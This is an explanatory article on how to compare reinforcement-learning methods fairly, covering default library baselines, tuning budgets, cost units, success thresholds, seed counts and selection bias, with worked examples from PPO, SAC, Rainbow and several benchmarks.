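# How to compare reinforcement-learning methods fairly: default baselines, time and step budgets, success thresholds and the number of seeds

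## What is being compared when two reinforcement-learning methods are compared?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Researchers use it to control simulated and real robots, play games and train language models. A paper introducing a new method usually reports that it learns faster than an established one or performs better after training. The meaning of that claim depends on decisions the experimenters made beforehand: how they configured the established method, how they measured training time or steps, what they counted as success, and how many times they repeated the training.

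The learning program is called the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. In most research, the environment is a second program, such as a physics simulator. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes their interaction as a loop. The agent's *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, picks an action based on what the agent has observed so far. The environment returns a new observation, and the agent updates its internal state and acts again. The environment also returns a *reward*, which is a single number. One action and the environment's response make one *environment step*. In Half-Cheetah, a standard test task, the action sets the torques on six joints of a simulated two-legged runner, and the reward rises with forward speed. In modern methods, the policy is a neural network, and learning changes its weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable.

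An *episode* is a sequence of steps that starts from an initial position and ends when the agent reaches a goal, fails, or hits a time limit. The *return* is the total reward in one episode, G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T for an episode of T steps. Many methods internally multiply later rewards by a discount factor, often 0.99 per step, so that a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its value. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments in the field, treats that factor as part of the method wherever the task itself has no discounting, so the score to report is the undiscounted sum of rewards.

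A *run* is one complete training of an agent from scratch. Its *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generators, which determine the network's initial weights, the random part of the agent's choices and any chance events in the environment. "Five seeds" means five independent runs. A run's *learning curve* plots return against environment steps. Patterson and colleagues show one from a small maze. The agent first reaches the goal by chance in under 200 steps, then takes so long over its next episode that the curve stays flat near zero, and finally reaches the goal reliably in 15 to 17 steps. Two methods can be compared by the speed of learning, the final level of the curve or its average height, and their ranking may differ on each.

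*Hyperparameters* are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. Patterson and colleagues compare a method with all its hyperparameters specified to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and each trained agent to one rat. Testing one rat from each subspecies would not be enough to rank them. Similarly, an experiment in reinforcement learning compares two populations of agents, each produced by one method with one set of hyperparameter values on one task, and the experimenters see only a sample from each. A method's name alone does not identify a population, because the population also depends on the hyperparameters.

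### How PPO and SAC learn

Two methods serve most often as the established baseline in control tasks, and they treat their data in opposite ways.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once, and estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. It then goes over this batch several times in small random portions, making the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so. A clipping rule discourages large changes. At the usual setting of 0.2, the training objective stops rewarding increases in a good action's probability once it is 20% higher than under the policy that collected the data. PPO then discards the batch and collects a new one, because the old data came from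 an earlier version of the policy. On simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues collected 2,048 steps at a time and made ten passes in portions of 64, which comes to 320 network updates per batch. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this "controlled reuse of recently on-policy data", where *on-policy* means that the data come from the policy being trained.

Soft Actor-Critic, or SAC (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), is an *off-policy* method, meaning that it can learn from data collected by earlier versions of its policy. It stores every step in a *replay buffer*, which holds up to a million past steps. After each new environment step, it draws 256 stored steps at random and makes one round of updates from them. Old data remain usable because SAC also trains a critic, a second kind of network that estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given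 action in a given situation. The critic can learn this from a step taken long ago by a much worse policy, and the policy then shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highly. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, since a single critic tends to be too optimistic. It also adds a reward bonus for keeping the agent's behaviour random, which encourages exploration.

Over a million environment steps, SAC at these settings makes a million rounds of updates and draws each stored step 256 times on average. PPO at its settings makes about 156,000 updates and uses each step ten times. SAC therefore learns more from each step but uses more computation on it. PPO was designed to make repeated passes over the same data, so Haarnoja and colleagues overstate the contrast when they write that PPO and its relatives need new samples for each gradient step, though they are right that PPO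 reuses data less than SAC. Two methods given the same number of environment steps may therefore have had different amounts of training. For this reason, *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, controls how often SAC replays each step as well as how many steps it takes.

### Why the comparison is harder than in supervised learning

In supervised learning, two image classifiers can be compared fairly by training them on the same labelled images and testing them on the same set of images that neither has seen. Patterson and colleagues open their guide by explaining why this does not carry over to reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data by acting, and the quality of those data depends on what it has already learned. An agent that happens to find a reward early will collect more experience near that reward and improve from it.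 Another agent with the same design may spend the same period in an area without rewards and learn mostly about that area.

Small chance differences in the initial weights or the first few hundred steps can grow during training. In the best-known demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) took ten runs of one method with identical settings and split them into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed significantly in a statistical test.

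In reinforcement learning, experimenters usually score an agent in the same environment where it trains, and often choose the hyperparameters there too. Supervised learning has cross-validation, which sets part of the data aside for choosing hyperparameters, but Patterson and colleagues see no general equivalent in reinforcement learning. Simulation does, however, let experimenters repeat a run exactly, give two methods the same starting positions, and train as many agents as the computing budget allows.

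### Four choices behind "A beats B"

Suppose a paper proposes method A and reports that it beats an older method B.

Researchers who compare their new method with an existing one must choose settings for both. They have probably spent months adjusting their own method, while the existing one may run at its software library's default settings, which someone chose for other tasks. Patterson and colleagues show how this can make a new method look better than it is. On the Lunar Lander task, a plain learning agent under a new name appeared to beat the well-known method DQN until they retuned DQN for the task.

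Anyone comparing two methods must also choose a unit for measuring the training budget. Environment steps are the most common, but a paper can count episodes, seconds or network updates instead. Episodes mislead most easily because their lengths can differ so much. An agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode may look far better in its second than a rival that found the goal after 100 steps, but it has had about 100 times as much experience. The ranking of PPO and SAC can reverse depending on whether steps or seconds are counted. *FlashSAC* (2026) reports that PPO did particularly badly on tasks with a single copy of the environment and few steps allowed. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), PPO collected data from 2,048 copies in parallel and often reached high returns in less wall-clock time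 than SAC in its default configuration. The robotics text *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends neither in general and advises readers to consider whether interaction or computing time is scarcer.

The criterion of success can change which method wins, even on the same runs. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with ACER, an earlier method that reuses stored experience, on 49 Atari games and reported results under two criteria. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 by average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners. ACER won 28 and PPO 19 by average reward over the last 100 episodes, which favours strong final performance.

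Finally, comparisons differ in the number of runs. Schulman and colleagues used three per task, and Haarnoja and colleagues used five. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs almost always too few to support a strong claim.

An invented example shows the four side by side. The original claim is that A needs half as many environment steps as B to reach a return of 300, averaged over three runs each. Each of the other rows changes only one thing.

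| What changes | Method A | Method B | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the original claim | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | A |
| Configuration: someone tunes B's learning rate | 100,000 steps | 80,000 steps | B |
| Unit of cost: seconds, with A at 500 steps per second and B at 2,000 | 200 seconds | 100 seconds | B |
| Criterion: a return of 400 | levels off at 350, never arrives | 260,000 steps | B |
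| Number of runs: ten each | 212,000 steps | 200,000 steps | B |

In the last row, A's first three runs were lucky and its next seven averaged 260,000 steps, while B's average stayed the same. The original row is accurate for its six runs, but it supports "A is faster" only if the reader wants B untuned, cares about steps, accepts 300 as the success threshold and believes that three runs are typical.

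### Random error and systematic error

The last row of the table differs in kind from the three above it. A's luck in its first three runs is a *random error*, because those runs happened to be unrepresentative and a larger sample would probably have corrected the error. B's poor learning rate pushes every run in the same direction, so it is a *systematic error*, at least for a reader who wants to know which method is faster when both are well configured.

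A line of arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Write the measured difference between the two averages as

D = Δ + b + e,

where Δ is the difference the experimenters want to know, b the systematic error and e the random error. With n independent runs of each method, the typical size of e is √((σ_A² + σ_B²)/n), where σ_A and σ_B measure how widely single runs of A and B scatter. Four times as many runs halve it. The number n does not appear in b. Suppose that the original averages, 100,000 steps for A and 200,000 for untuned B, had held up over a thousand runs. The confidence interval, the range that expresses uncertainty about an average, would then be very narrow, and it would sit around an advantage of 100,000 steps for A. With B tuned, A is 20,000 steps slower. The extra runs have bought a precise answer to a question the reader did not ask.

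Whether it is an error to run a baseline at its default settings depends on what is being compared. Someone choosing between two software packages to use as they come wants results at the default settings, and Patterson and colleagues accept default settings for such comparisons. They object when researchers present the results as facts about the underlying methods.

Patterson and colleagues' re-examination of a published result shows both kinds of error. Haarnoja and colleagues had reported that SAC clearly outperformed DDPG, an older off-policy method. Patterson and colleagues repeated the comparison on Half-Cheetah with 30 runs instead of the original five. When they followed the published description, they got a lower average for SAC than the paper reports. Their average matched the reported one after they added an opening phase of 10,000 purely random actions, which they found in code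 examples but not in the paper. The spread between runs stayed wider than in the original, as one would expect when the shaded band marks the best and worst of 30 runs instead of five.

DDPG had different problems. Patterson and colleagues could not establish which of two pieces of connecting code the original experiments used for it, and one of the two seems to contain a bug. When an episode hits its time limit, that code can treat the runner's last position as having no future reward, although the runner could have kept going. They then gave DDPG settings that others had already tuned and a different kind of exploration noise. With these changes, and without the random opening phase for either method, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. Additional runs with the old settings would not have revealed this, however many there were. The result covers only one task and doesn't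 change SAC's results on harder ones.

More runs help only if the experimenters report all of them. When Patterson and colleagues kept only the best five of their 30 runs for each method, the curves came closer still to the published ones. This shows that picking among seeds turns random error into systematic error, and a reader who sees only the finished plot can't tell which kind it contains. It doesn't show that anyone selected runs in 2018, since five lucky runs would look the same.

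## What does a baseline run at its default settings measure?

Reinforcement-learning libraries such as the widely used Stable-Baselines3 let a user train a PPO agent in a few lines of code, because they supply a working implementation and fill in every hyperparameter the user leaves out. A comparison method run with these default values is a *default baseline*. The significance of beating one depends on where the defaults came from and how the author chose the new method's settings.

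### Where the defaults come from

Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* sets PPO's default batch size, number of passes, portion size, clip range, learning rate (0.0003) and discount factor (0.99) to the values used in the simulated-robot experiments described in the previous section. Schulman and colleagues ran those experiments on seven tasks, including Half-Cheetah, with a million environment steps per run. Of these six settings, they report searching over values only for the clip range. They tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with three seeds on each task and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The average scores were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70, respectively. The default of 0.2 is therefore the best of three values, each tested in 21 runs on one family of tasks.

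Schulman and colleagues used different settings for Atari games. They collected 1,024 steps at a time from eight copies of the game, made three passes over the data instead of ten, shrank the clip range from 0.1 to zero over training, and added a small bonus for random behaviour. The maintainers of Stable-Baselines3 chose the robotics settings as the library's PPO defaults. *Migrating from Stable-Baselines*, their guide for users of the previous version, states that these defaults are tuned for continuous control, meaning tasks where an action is a quantity such as a torque. It refers Atari users to the RL Baselines3 Zoo, a companion project with tuned settings and trained agents.

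Most of Stable-Baselines3's default settings for DQN came from a paper on Atari. Until March 2024, a default DQN agent collected 50,000 steps before it began to learn, a value that came from Atari, according to the library's *Changelog*. An experimenter who gave it 50,000 steps on a small task would have measured an agent that had never updated its network. The maintainers then reduced the value to 100. In the same release, they changed how often DDPG and its successor TD3 update their networks, to make them more consistent with SAC, but kept their network sizes the same for backward compatibility. "DDPG at default settings" therefore refers to different configurations before and after that release.

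### PPO's defaults on CartPole

In CartPole, a standard first exercise in reinforcement learning, the agent pushes a cart left or right at every step to keep a pole balanced on it. Each step earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far, the cart leaves its track or 500 steps have passed. Stable-Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing CartPole-v1* lists the Zoo's tuned settings for the task.

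| Setting | Library default | Zoo setting for CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the environment | the user decides; one if unspecified | 8 |
| Steps per copy before each round of learning | 2,048 | 32 |
| Batch size (the product of the two rows above) | 2,048 with one copy | 256 |
| Size of the portions | 64 | 256 |
| Passes over each batch | 10 | 20 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003, constant | 0.001, falling linearly to zero |
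| Clip range | 0.2, constant | 0.2, falling linearly to zero |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Advantage parameter λ | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Bonus for random behaviour | 0 | 0 |
| Length of training | the user decides | 100,000 steps |

The batch size probably matters most when training is short. PPO keeps its policy fixed while it collects a batch. An untrained CartPole agent drops the pole after about 20 steps, so at the default settings it fails roughly a hundred times before its first update. With the Zoo's tuned settings, it starts learning after 256 steps. Over 100,000 steps, the default agent completes 49 rounds of collecting and learning, while the tuned agent completes 391. The default agent makes more network updates, about 15,700 against 7,800, because it splits each batch into 32 portions, but it makes them on older data. The tuned agent uses the whole batch for every update, which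 averages out more of the noise, and goes over each batch 20 times.

The learning rate in the tuned configuration starts more than three times as high as the default and stays above it for the first 70% of training. It falls towards zero together with the clip range, which protects against late updates that would damage an agent already able to balance the pole. Both schedules depend on the planned length of training. After 50,000 steps, the learning rate is still 0.0005 in a run planned for 100,000 steps, but zero in a run planned for 50,000.

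The last two differences, in γ and λ, affect how PPO judges an action. PPO's second network, the critic, predicts the reward still to come from a state s, written V(s). After each step PPO computes how far the outcome differed from that prediction,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

and adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights to estimate how much better the action was than expected:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

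At the default settings γλ is 0.94, and a surprise ten steps later counts for 54% of its value. With the Zoo's settings γλ is 0.78, and the same surprise counts for 9%. A bad push on CartPole shows in the pole's angle within a few steps, so the shorter window loses little and keeps out the noise of later pushes. It also suits the Zoo's short collection periods, because the first term cut off after 32 steps would have a weight of only 0.04%, compared with 14% at the default γ and λ. Copying only the 32-step period from the Zoo would therefore give a configuration that nobody had tuned. The lower γ also halves the largest value the critic has to learn to predict, from 100 to 50, and probably changes the best behaviour very little on a task that gives the same reward at every step.

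"PPO at default settings" does not fix the batch size, because the user chooses the number of environment copies. The CartPole example in the Stable-Baselines3 documentation uses four copies and a budget of 25,000 steps. Four copies make a batch of 8,192 steps, so the agent gets only four rounds of learning, and the fourth comes after the run has exceeded its budget. According to a note above the example, the trained agents may not solve the task, and the Zoo has better settings.

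The settings alone do not show how much the defaults lower the return on CartPole, but a maintainer of the library has published results for Pendulum, another small balancing task. In *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning* (April 2025), Raffin reports that default PPO gets an average return of about −1,000 after 100,000 steps, while the best achievable is around −200. He then searched over the learning rate, the discount factor, the steps per batch and the shape of the network's activation function. Within two minutes and 21 trials, he found a configuration that scored −198 after 40,000 steps. That score somewhat overstates how good the configuration is, because it is the best of 21 noisy results, and Raffin advises repeating the top trials with new seeds. Still, such luck would hardly explain a gap of 800. Pendulum is also a continuous-control task, the kind for which the defaults were meant.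 Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* tells users "don't expect the default ones to work in every environment."

### The case for leaving the baseline alone

Many people who install a library never search for hyperparameters, and some cannot, for example because every trial on a physical robot takes time and wears out the machine. For these users, a default result is the best available forecast of the performance they will get. It also counts against a method that is hard to configure, a difficulty that a comparison of tuned methods can hide. When Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO, they listed success on a variety of problems without hyperparameter tuning among the qualities the field still lacked. If PPO fails on a simple task at its default settings, that is a fair finding against it by its designers' own standard.

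Using default settings also avoids the compute needed to search for better ones. The standard search budget in RL Baselines3 Zoo is 500 trials for one method on one task. At that rate, a paper with six baselines and ten tasks would need 30,000 trials before the comparison began, and requiring this would exclude most university groups.

A default baseline is also easier to trust. Someone else chose its settings, usually before the new method existed, so the new method's author could not have skewed them. An author who tunes a rival method decides which settings to search, over what range and for how long, and has an incentive to stop early. A baseline labelled "tuned" may therefore still be weak. A default baseline has no undisclosed tuning behind it, and any reader with the same version of the library can rerun it.

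Defaults work particularly well when an experimenter wants to isolate the effect of one ingredient. In *The Blindfolded Controller*, Khan, Dixit and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on Lunar Lander, starting either from random weights or from a policy that had first learned to imitate a pretrained model that chooses actions from a written description of the situation. Both versions used PPO's default hyperparameters, so only the starting weights differed. With imitation, PPO reached an average return of 200 after 216,000 steps. Without it, PPO had not reached 200 after a million steps. If Khan and colleagues had tuned the two versions separately, readers could not tell how much of the difference came from the imitation.

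This shows that the head start helps PPO *at these settings*. Khan and colleagues go further when they choose Lunar Lander as a task on which reinforcement learning alone struggles. Their evidence for that comes from a default configuration, but its maintainers recommend looking up better values, and the Zoo has an entry for Lunar Lander. A tuned PPO might close much of the gap, or it might benefit more from the head start and widen it.

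### When equal treatment is only apparent

The usual objection to running a baseline at its default settings is that the new method has no defaults and, unlike the baseline, has been tuned. Its developers adjusted it, usually on the tasks that later appear in the paper, and even those who never ran a formal search will have discarded the versions that failed.

This can be written down. Let J_A be the average return of the new method with its chosen settings, J_B(default) that of the baseline as shipped, and J_B(tuned) what the baseline would reach after a comparable search. Then

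J_A − J_B(default) = [J_A − J_B(tuned)] + [J_B(tuned) − J_B(default)].

The left side is what the author measured. The first bracket is what most readers want to know, and the second is what the baseline would have gained from tuning. If the search includes the default configuration and correctly identifies the best one, the second bracket cannot be negative, so skipping the tuning can only favour the new method. This is an example of the systematic error b from the previous section, and more runs will not shrink it. There are several competing ways to make the search comparable.

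The second bracket can be larger than the whole reported difference. *CRAX* contains a clear example, in an experiment with no new method to favour. The benchmark compares methods that must earn reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. Three of them, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O, are versions of PPO with a safety constraint added. A fourth, FOCOPS, restrains its policy changes by other means and has no clip range. All four started from shared settings that follow Brax, a library for fast simulation, where the clip range is 0.3. Because the Brax defaults "were tuned for unconstrained locomotion", the CRAX team varied one setting at a time on three tasks, with three seeds and 300 million steps per configuration. These are the rewards on Point Push, a navigation task with hazards to avoid:

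| Clip range | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS (no clip range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, the Brax value | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| 0.2 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 50.3 |

At the shared settings, FOCOPS leads by a wide margin and is 25.0 points ahead of PPOLag. When the PPO variants use a clip range of 0.1, FOCOPS comes last, 30.9 points behind PPOLag. Its lead over PPOLag came from the 55.9 points that PPOLag gains from the lower clip range (25.0 = −30.9 + 55.9). Tuning FOCOPS as well would not have made up the difference, at least within the values tried, since its best reward in the sweep was 53.5. The PPO variants' gains came with little extra harm, which was between 24.9 and 25.9 at the lowest clip range, against a limit of 25.

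All three methods improved at both reductions, by amounts that look far too large to be ordinary variation between seeds, even with only three seeds. The size of the effect depends on the task. On Point Goal, the same change raised the three methods only from about 34 to about 37, just above FOCOPS at 36.8, and with three seeds that change in ranking means little.

Two details of this example count against the case for defaults. First, all four methods received the same shared settings, but the clip range affected only three of them, so a poor value handicapped only those three. Second, a PPO variant with Stable-Baselines3's default clip range of 0.2 would have beaten FOCOPS on Point Push without any search, so the ranking depended on which library's default the experimenters inherited. CRAX's main comparison, with ten seeds and 500 million steps, also uses a clip range of 0.3, so the strong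 results it reports for FOCOPS on navigation tasks may be partly due to that choice.

### One method, several programs

Two libraries can produce different results for the same method with the same listed settings, because a published description leaves many details to the programmer. In *Practical Tips for Reliable RL*, Raffin (2023) showed an audience two learning curves and asked which algorithm was better. Both curves came from A2C, an older relative of PPO, but with different values for a constant that prevents division by zero in the optimiser, 0.0000001 in one and 0.00001 in the other.

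*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* compared three public programs for TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. With the same hyperparameters, five runs each and two million steps, they reached average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on Half-Cheetah. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the program that had scored 205 came first with 2,828, and the other two reached 2,674 and 1,303. An author could have picked a weak TRPO baseline for either task and truthfully called it a standard implementation. Settings that papers often treated as minor had effects just as large. In the same paper, PPO's average return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61 when its policy network had layers of 400 and 300 units instead of two layers of 64. The larger network's behaviour changed far more at each update, so it would probably have needed a different clip range or learning rate as well.

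Large-scale experiments published in 2020 tested more than 50 such choices in methods similar to PPO. One result was that reusing the same data more can help PPO but hurt a simpler policy-gradient method, so a good value for one method can't be assumed to suit another.

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of gap between two implementations of SAC. Starting from these implementations, the researchers had a language model rewrite the code of reinforcement-learning methods and kept the versions that scored best. Their own starting implementation reached an average return of 5,094 on Half-Cheetah after a million steps, while the one from CleanRL, a library that puts each method into a single file, reached 11,002. Each figure averages three runs, with standard deviations of about 200 and 90, so chance is unlikely to explain the twofold difference. The implementations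 may differ in their settings as well as their code, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

The gain measured for the search depends largely on the program it starts from. On Half-Cheetah, Li and colleagues improved their own SAC by 77.7%, to a score of 9,054, but improved CleanRL's by only 0.6%. Their improved SAC still scored almost 2,000 points below CleanRL's unmodified version. Half-Cheetah is an extreme case. Across nine locomotion tasks, four of which used another open-source SAC in place of CleanRL's, the median gain was 20.1% from their own implementation and 2.6% from the public ones. The search did find real improvements, since the program evolved from their own SAC outscored the unmodified public version on five of the nine tasks. Li and colleagues also compare every evolved program only with the one it started from, which is the right way to credit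 the search. But a paper that reported only the gains from their own SAC would have left readers with a much higher opinion of what the search adds to the SAC implementations other people already use.

In *How Stable are Baselines*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, Janssens (2025) compared PPO, SAC and TD3 in three libraries that researchers use, Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL. The implementations could largely match the results in the original papers, but the same method sometimes performed significantly differently across libraries even with the same hyperparameters. The ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same across libraries when the settings were identical, but not when each library ran at its own defaults. With five runs per configuration and a limited set of tasks, Janssens cannot put a precise figure on the disagreement, but the results are consistent with defaults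 adding differences beyond those in the code.

Janssens also describes a larger test by Hundal and colleagues (2025), who ran PPO with its original hyperparameters in five libraries on 56 Atari games. PPO beat human performance on half of the games in three of the libraries, but on fewer than 15% of them in the other two.

These results weaken the argument from trust. An author cannot alter a library's defaults but can choose the library, and that choice may decide the ranking. For CartPole, CleanRL trained its published PPO agent with batches of 512 steps, a bonus for random behaviour and a limit on how far the critic's predictions may move at each update. Stable-Baselines3 uses neither the bonus nor the limit by default. Without further detail, "PPO with default hyperparameters" could refer to either setup.

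Choosing a library openly, and for a reason unrelated to its scores, removes most of the suspicion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* also recommends checking that the baseline at least reproduces the performance its original authors reported. This check takes much less compute than a full search and would catch a broken or badly translated implementation, but it can't be used on a task the original authors never tried.

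### The Atari data-efficiency episode

In 2019, a default setting for how much an agent learns per step misled some reinforcement-learning researchers. Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe, a method that learns a model of an Atari game and trains the agent largely inside that model. They allowed it only 100,000 steps in the real game, about two hours of play, and reported that on most games it beat the best methods that don't use such a model, including Rainbow, an improved version of DQN.

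Rainbow's standard settings came from runs of 50 million steps, 500 times the budget of 100,000. In runs that long, it made sense to collect 20,000 steps before learning and then update the network once every four steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, those settings allow only 20,000 updates. SimPLe could train inside its learned model for any length of time without using more of the step budget. Kaiser and colleagues did adjust Rainbow, and described their version as highly tuned, but they did not find out how well it could perform with more frequent updates.

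In *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), van Hasselt and colleagues reasoned that a replay buffer can do much of what a learned model does, since both let an agent keep learning without new data. They had Rainbow start updating after 1,600 steps and then update at every step, for a total of about 98,000 updates, and adjusted a few other settings. This version was more data-efficient than the published model-based results. In *Do Recent Advancements in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Improve Data Efficiency?* (2020), Kielak reached a similar conclusion, mainly by allowing more frequent updates. Rainbow then matched or beat the model-based methods with a fraction of the computation, and Kielak proposed such a version as the baseline for all later work on sample efficiency.

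The episode removed the evidence for one advantage of learned models, but it did not show that they are useless, and later model-based methods could still surpass the adjusted Rainbow. The comparison gave both sides the same number of environment steps, but Rainbow's settings left most of its capacity to learn from them unused. PPO's default batch size has the same flaw on CartPole, because it comes from million-step runs and allows few rounds of learning in a short run. The CRAX team avoided this problem by having SAC replay each step 16 times on average.

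### What an author may claim

A default comparison measures one configuration of one program. For the result to be usable, the author has to name the library and its version, because defaults change between releases. The author also has to state the number of environment copies, because it changes PPO's batch, and explain how they chose the new method's settings. If each method had ten runs on CartPole and the average difference was too large to put down to chance, the claim would be: "On CartPole-v1, after 100,000 environment steps, our method, with settings we chose on this task, reached a higher average return over ten runs than PPO from Stable-Baselines3 2.9.0 with its default hyperparameters and one copy of the environment."

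## How can tuning effort be made equal and counted?

Tuning the baseline answers the objection to default settings only if its hyperparameter search was comparable with the new method's. Researchers have proposed protocols that equalise the search across methods, restrict it, plot the score against its length, or add the resources it uses to those used for learning. These protocols measure different things, so the ranking of two methods can depend on which protocol is used.

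### Equal budgets

The simplest rule is to give every method the same number of tries. Patterson and colleagues, in their guide to experiments, treat this as a minimum. If an experimenter tries six values for a method with one hyperparameter, a method with two should get six combinations, for example three values of one and two of the other. Automatic search tools make the rule easy to follow because the user sets the number of trials. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), which compares agents that look for weaknesses in computer networks, gave every method 250 trials of at most five million environment steps.

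Methods given the same number of trials can still use different numbers of steps. The search in that study could end a trial early if its score fell below the median of previous trials at the same point, so a method whose bad settings fail quickly would use fewer steps. Coverage can also differ, since six trials cover one hyperparameter much better than they cover two hyperparameters. Experimenters who care about coverage give the more complicated method more trials. In *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO's grid had 1,296 configurations for each version of a small test task, and the new method's had 3,456. The paper lists both grids, so readers can see that the new method had 2.7 times as many configurations.

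The search ranges matter as much as the number of trials, because 250 trials help little if every learning rate tried is too high. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, checked their ranges by testing whether the best tenth of trials lay near the edges more often than trials in general. The median difference across methods was 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges were probably wide enough.

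The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim as giving every algorithm a "comparable opportunity to perform well". It recommends reporting each method's search space, the number of trials, and whether the final evaluation reuses runs from the search.

### Why the best of many settings looks better than it is

A search picks the configuration with the highest average score, which is partly luck. Suppose every configuration of a method has a true average return of 300, and single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 60. With four runs per configuration, the averages scatter with a standard deviation of 60/√4 = 30. If the scatter is roughly bell-shaped, the best of M averages will exceed 300 by 30 × c_M on average, where c_M is the expected maximum of M draws from a standard normal distribution.

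| Configurations tried (M) | c_M | Expected best average, 4 runs each | Expected best average, 16 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 345 | 322 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 360 | 330 |
| 81 | 2.43 | 373 | 336 |

With four runs per configuration, a method tuned over 81 configurations would appear to score 28 points higher than an identical method tuned over nine, because of *selection bias*. Giving both methods the same number of trials cancels this bias if their results vary equally from run to run, but a noisier method still gains more from the search.

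The usual remedy is to rerun the winning configuration with new seeds and report only those runs. In the example, the new runs would average 300 however lucky the winner had been. This two-stage approach can still choose the wrong configuration. If one configuration truly averages 310 and another 300, the worse one will look better 41% of the time with four runs each. A hundred new runs would then give a very precise estimate of the worse configuration's performance without correcting the choice. Patterson and colleagues conclude that the two-stage approach tends to underestimate the best achievable performance and is overconfident about it, though they consider it much better than tuning by hand.

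Their alternative is to resample the runs from the search. For each configuration, they draw a new set from its existing runs, with repeats allowed. They then record the best average among the configurations and repeat the process many times. The spread of these best averages shows how much the outcome depends on which runs the search happened to contain. But because each repetition still records the best average, the results in the example above would again centre above 300, so an unbiased score still requires new seeds.

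Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured how far the scores of tuned configurations fall on new seeds. One of their tasks was Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link arm and loses a point for every step. They tuned PPO with random search and with DEHB, a tool that gives many configurations short runs and continues only the promising ones. They ran each search five times, with a budget of ten full training runs each time, and tested the best configuration from each on ten new seeds. The table gives the average number of points lost, so lower is better.

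| Seeds per configuration during tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With up to five tuning seeds, DEHB looked better than random search during tuning but did far worse on new seeds. The results varied a lot between searches (the 341 has a standard deviation of 183), but a gap of several hundred points is hard to dismiss on a task that normally stops at 500. Random search did better with three tuning seeds than with one, but using more brought no clear further gain. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder.

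These numbers also weaken the paper's claim that searches with ten full runs matched or beat the best single runs from sweeps of 125, because that comparison uses scores from the tuning seeds. On Acrobot, where lower is better, DEHB's 71 beats the sweep's 81, but the same configurations scored 341 on new seeds. The paper's larger experiments give better evidence that automatic search needs few runs, because they also tested the winners on unseen seeds. In those experiments, DEHB with 64 runs generally matched or beat a hand-tuned method whose settings had taken 810 runs to find.

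Eimer and colleagues recommend giving the new method and the baselines the same tuning budget and search space, then testing them all on the same seeds, none of which were used for tuning. Scoring the new method on its tuning seeds and the baseline on new ones would give the new method an advantage unrelated to how well it learns.

### One setting for many tasks

Tuning each method separately for each task takes more runs than most researchers can do. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often such tuning leads to a wrong ranking. On six small tasks, they compared DQN, a variant of DQN with a different training loss, and two older methods without neural networks. Each method had 48 or 72 configurations, and they ran every configuration 250 times on every task. They treated the ranking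 from all these runs as the truth, then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing small samples from the runs and counted how many reported the four methods in the wrong order.

| Task | 3 runs per configuration | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| CartPole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
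| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

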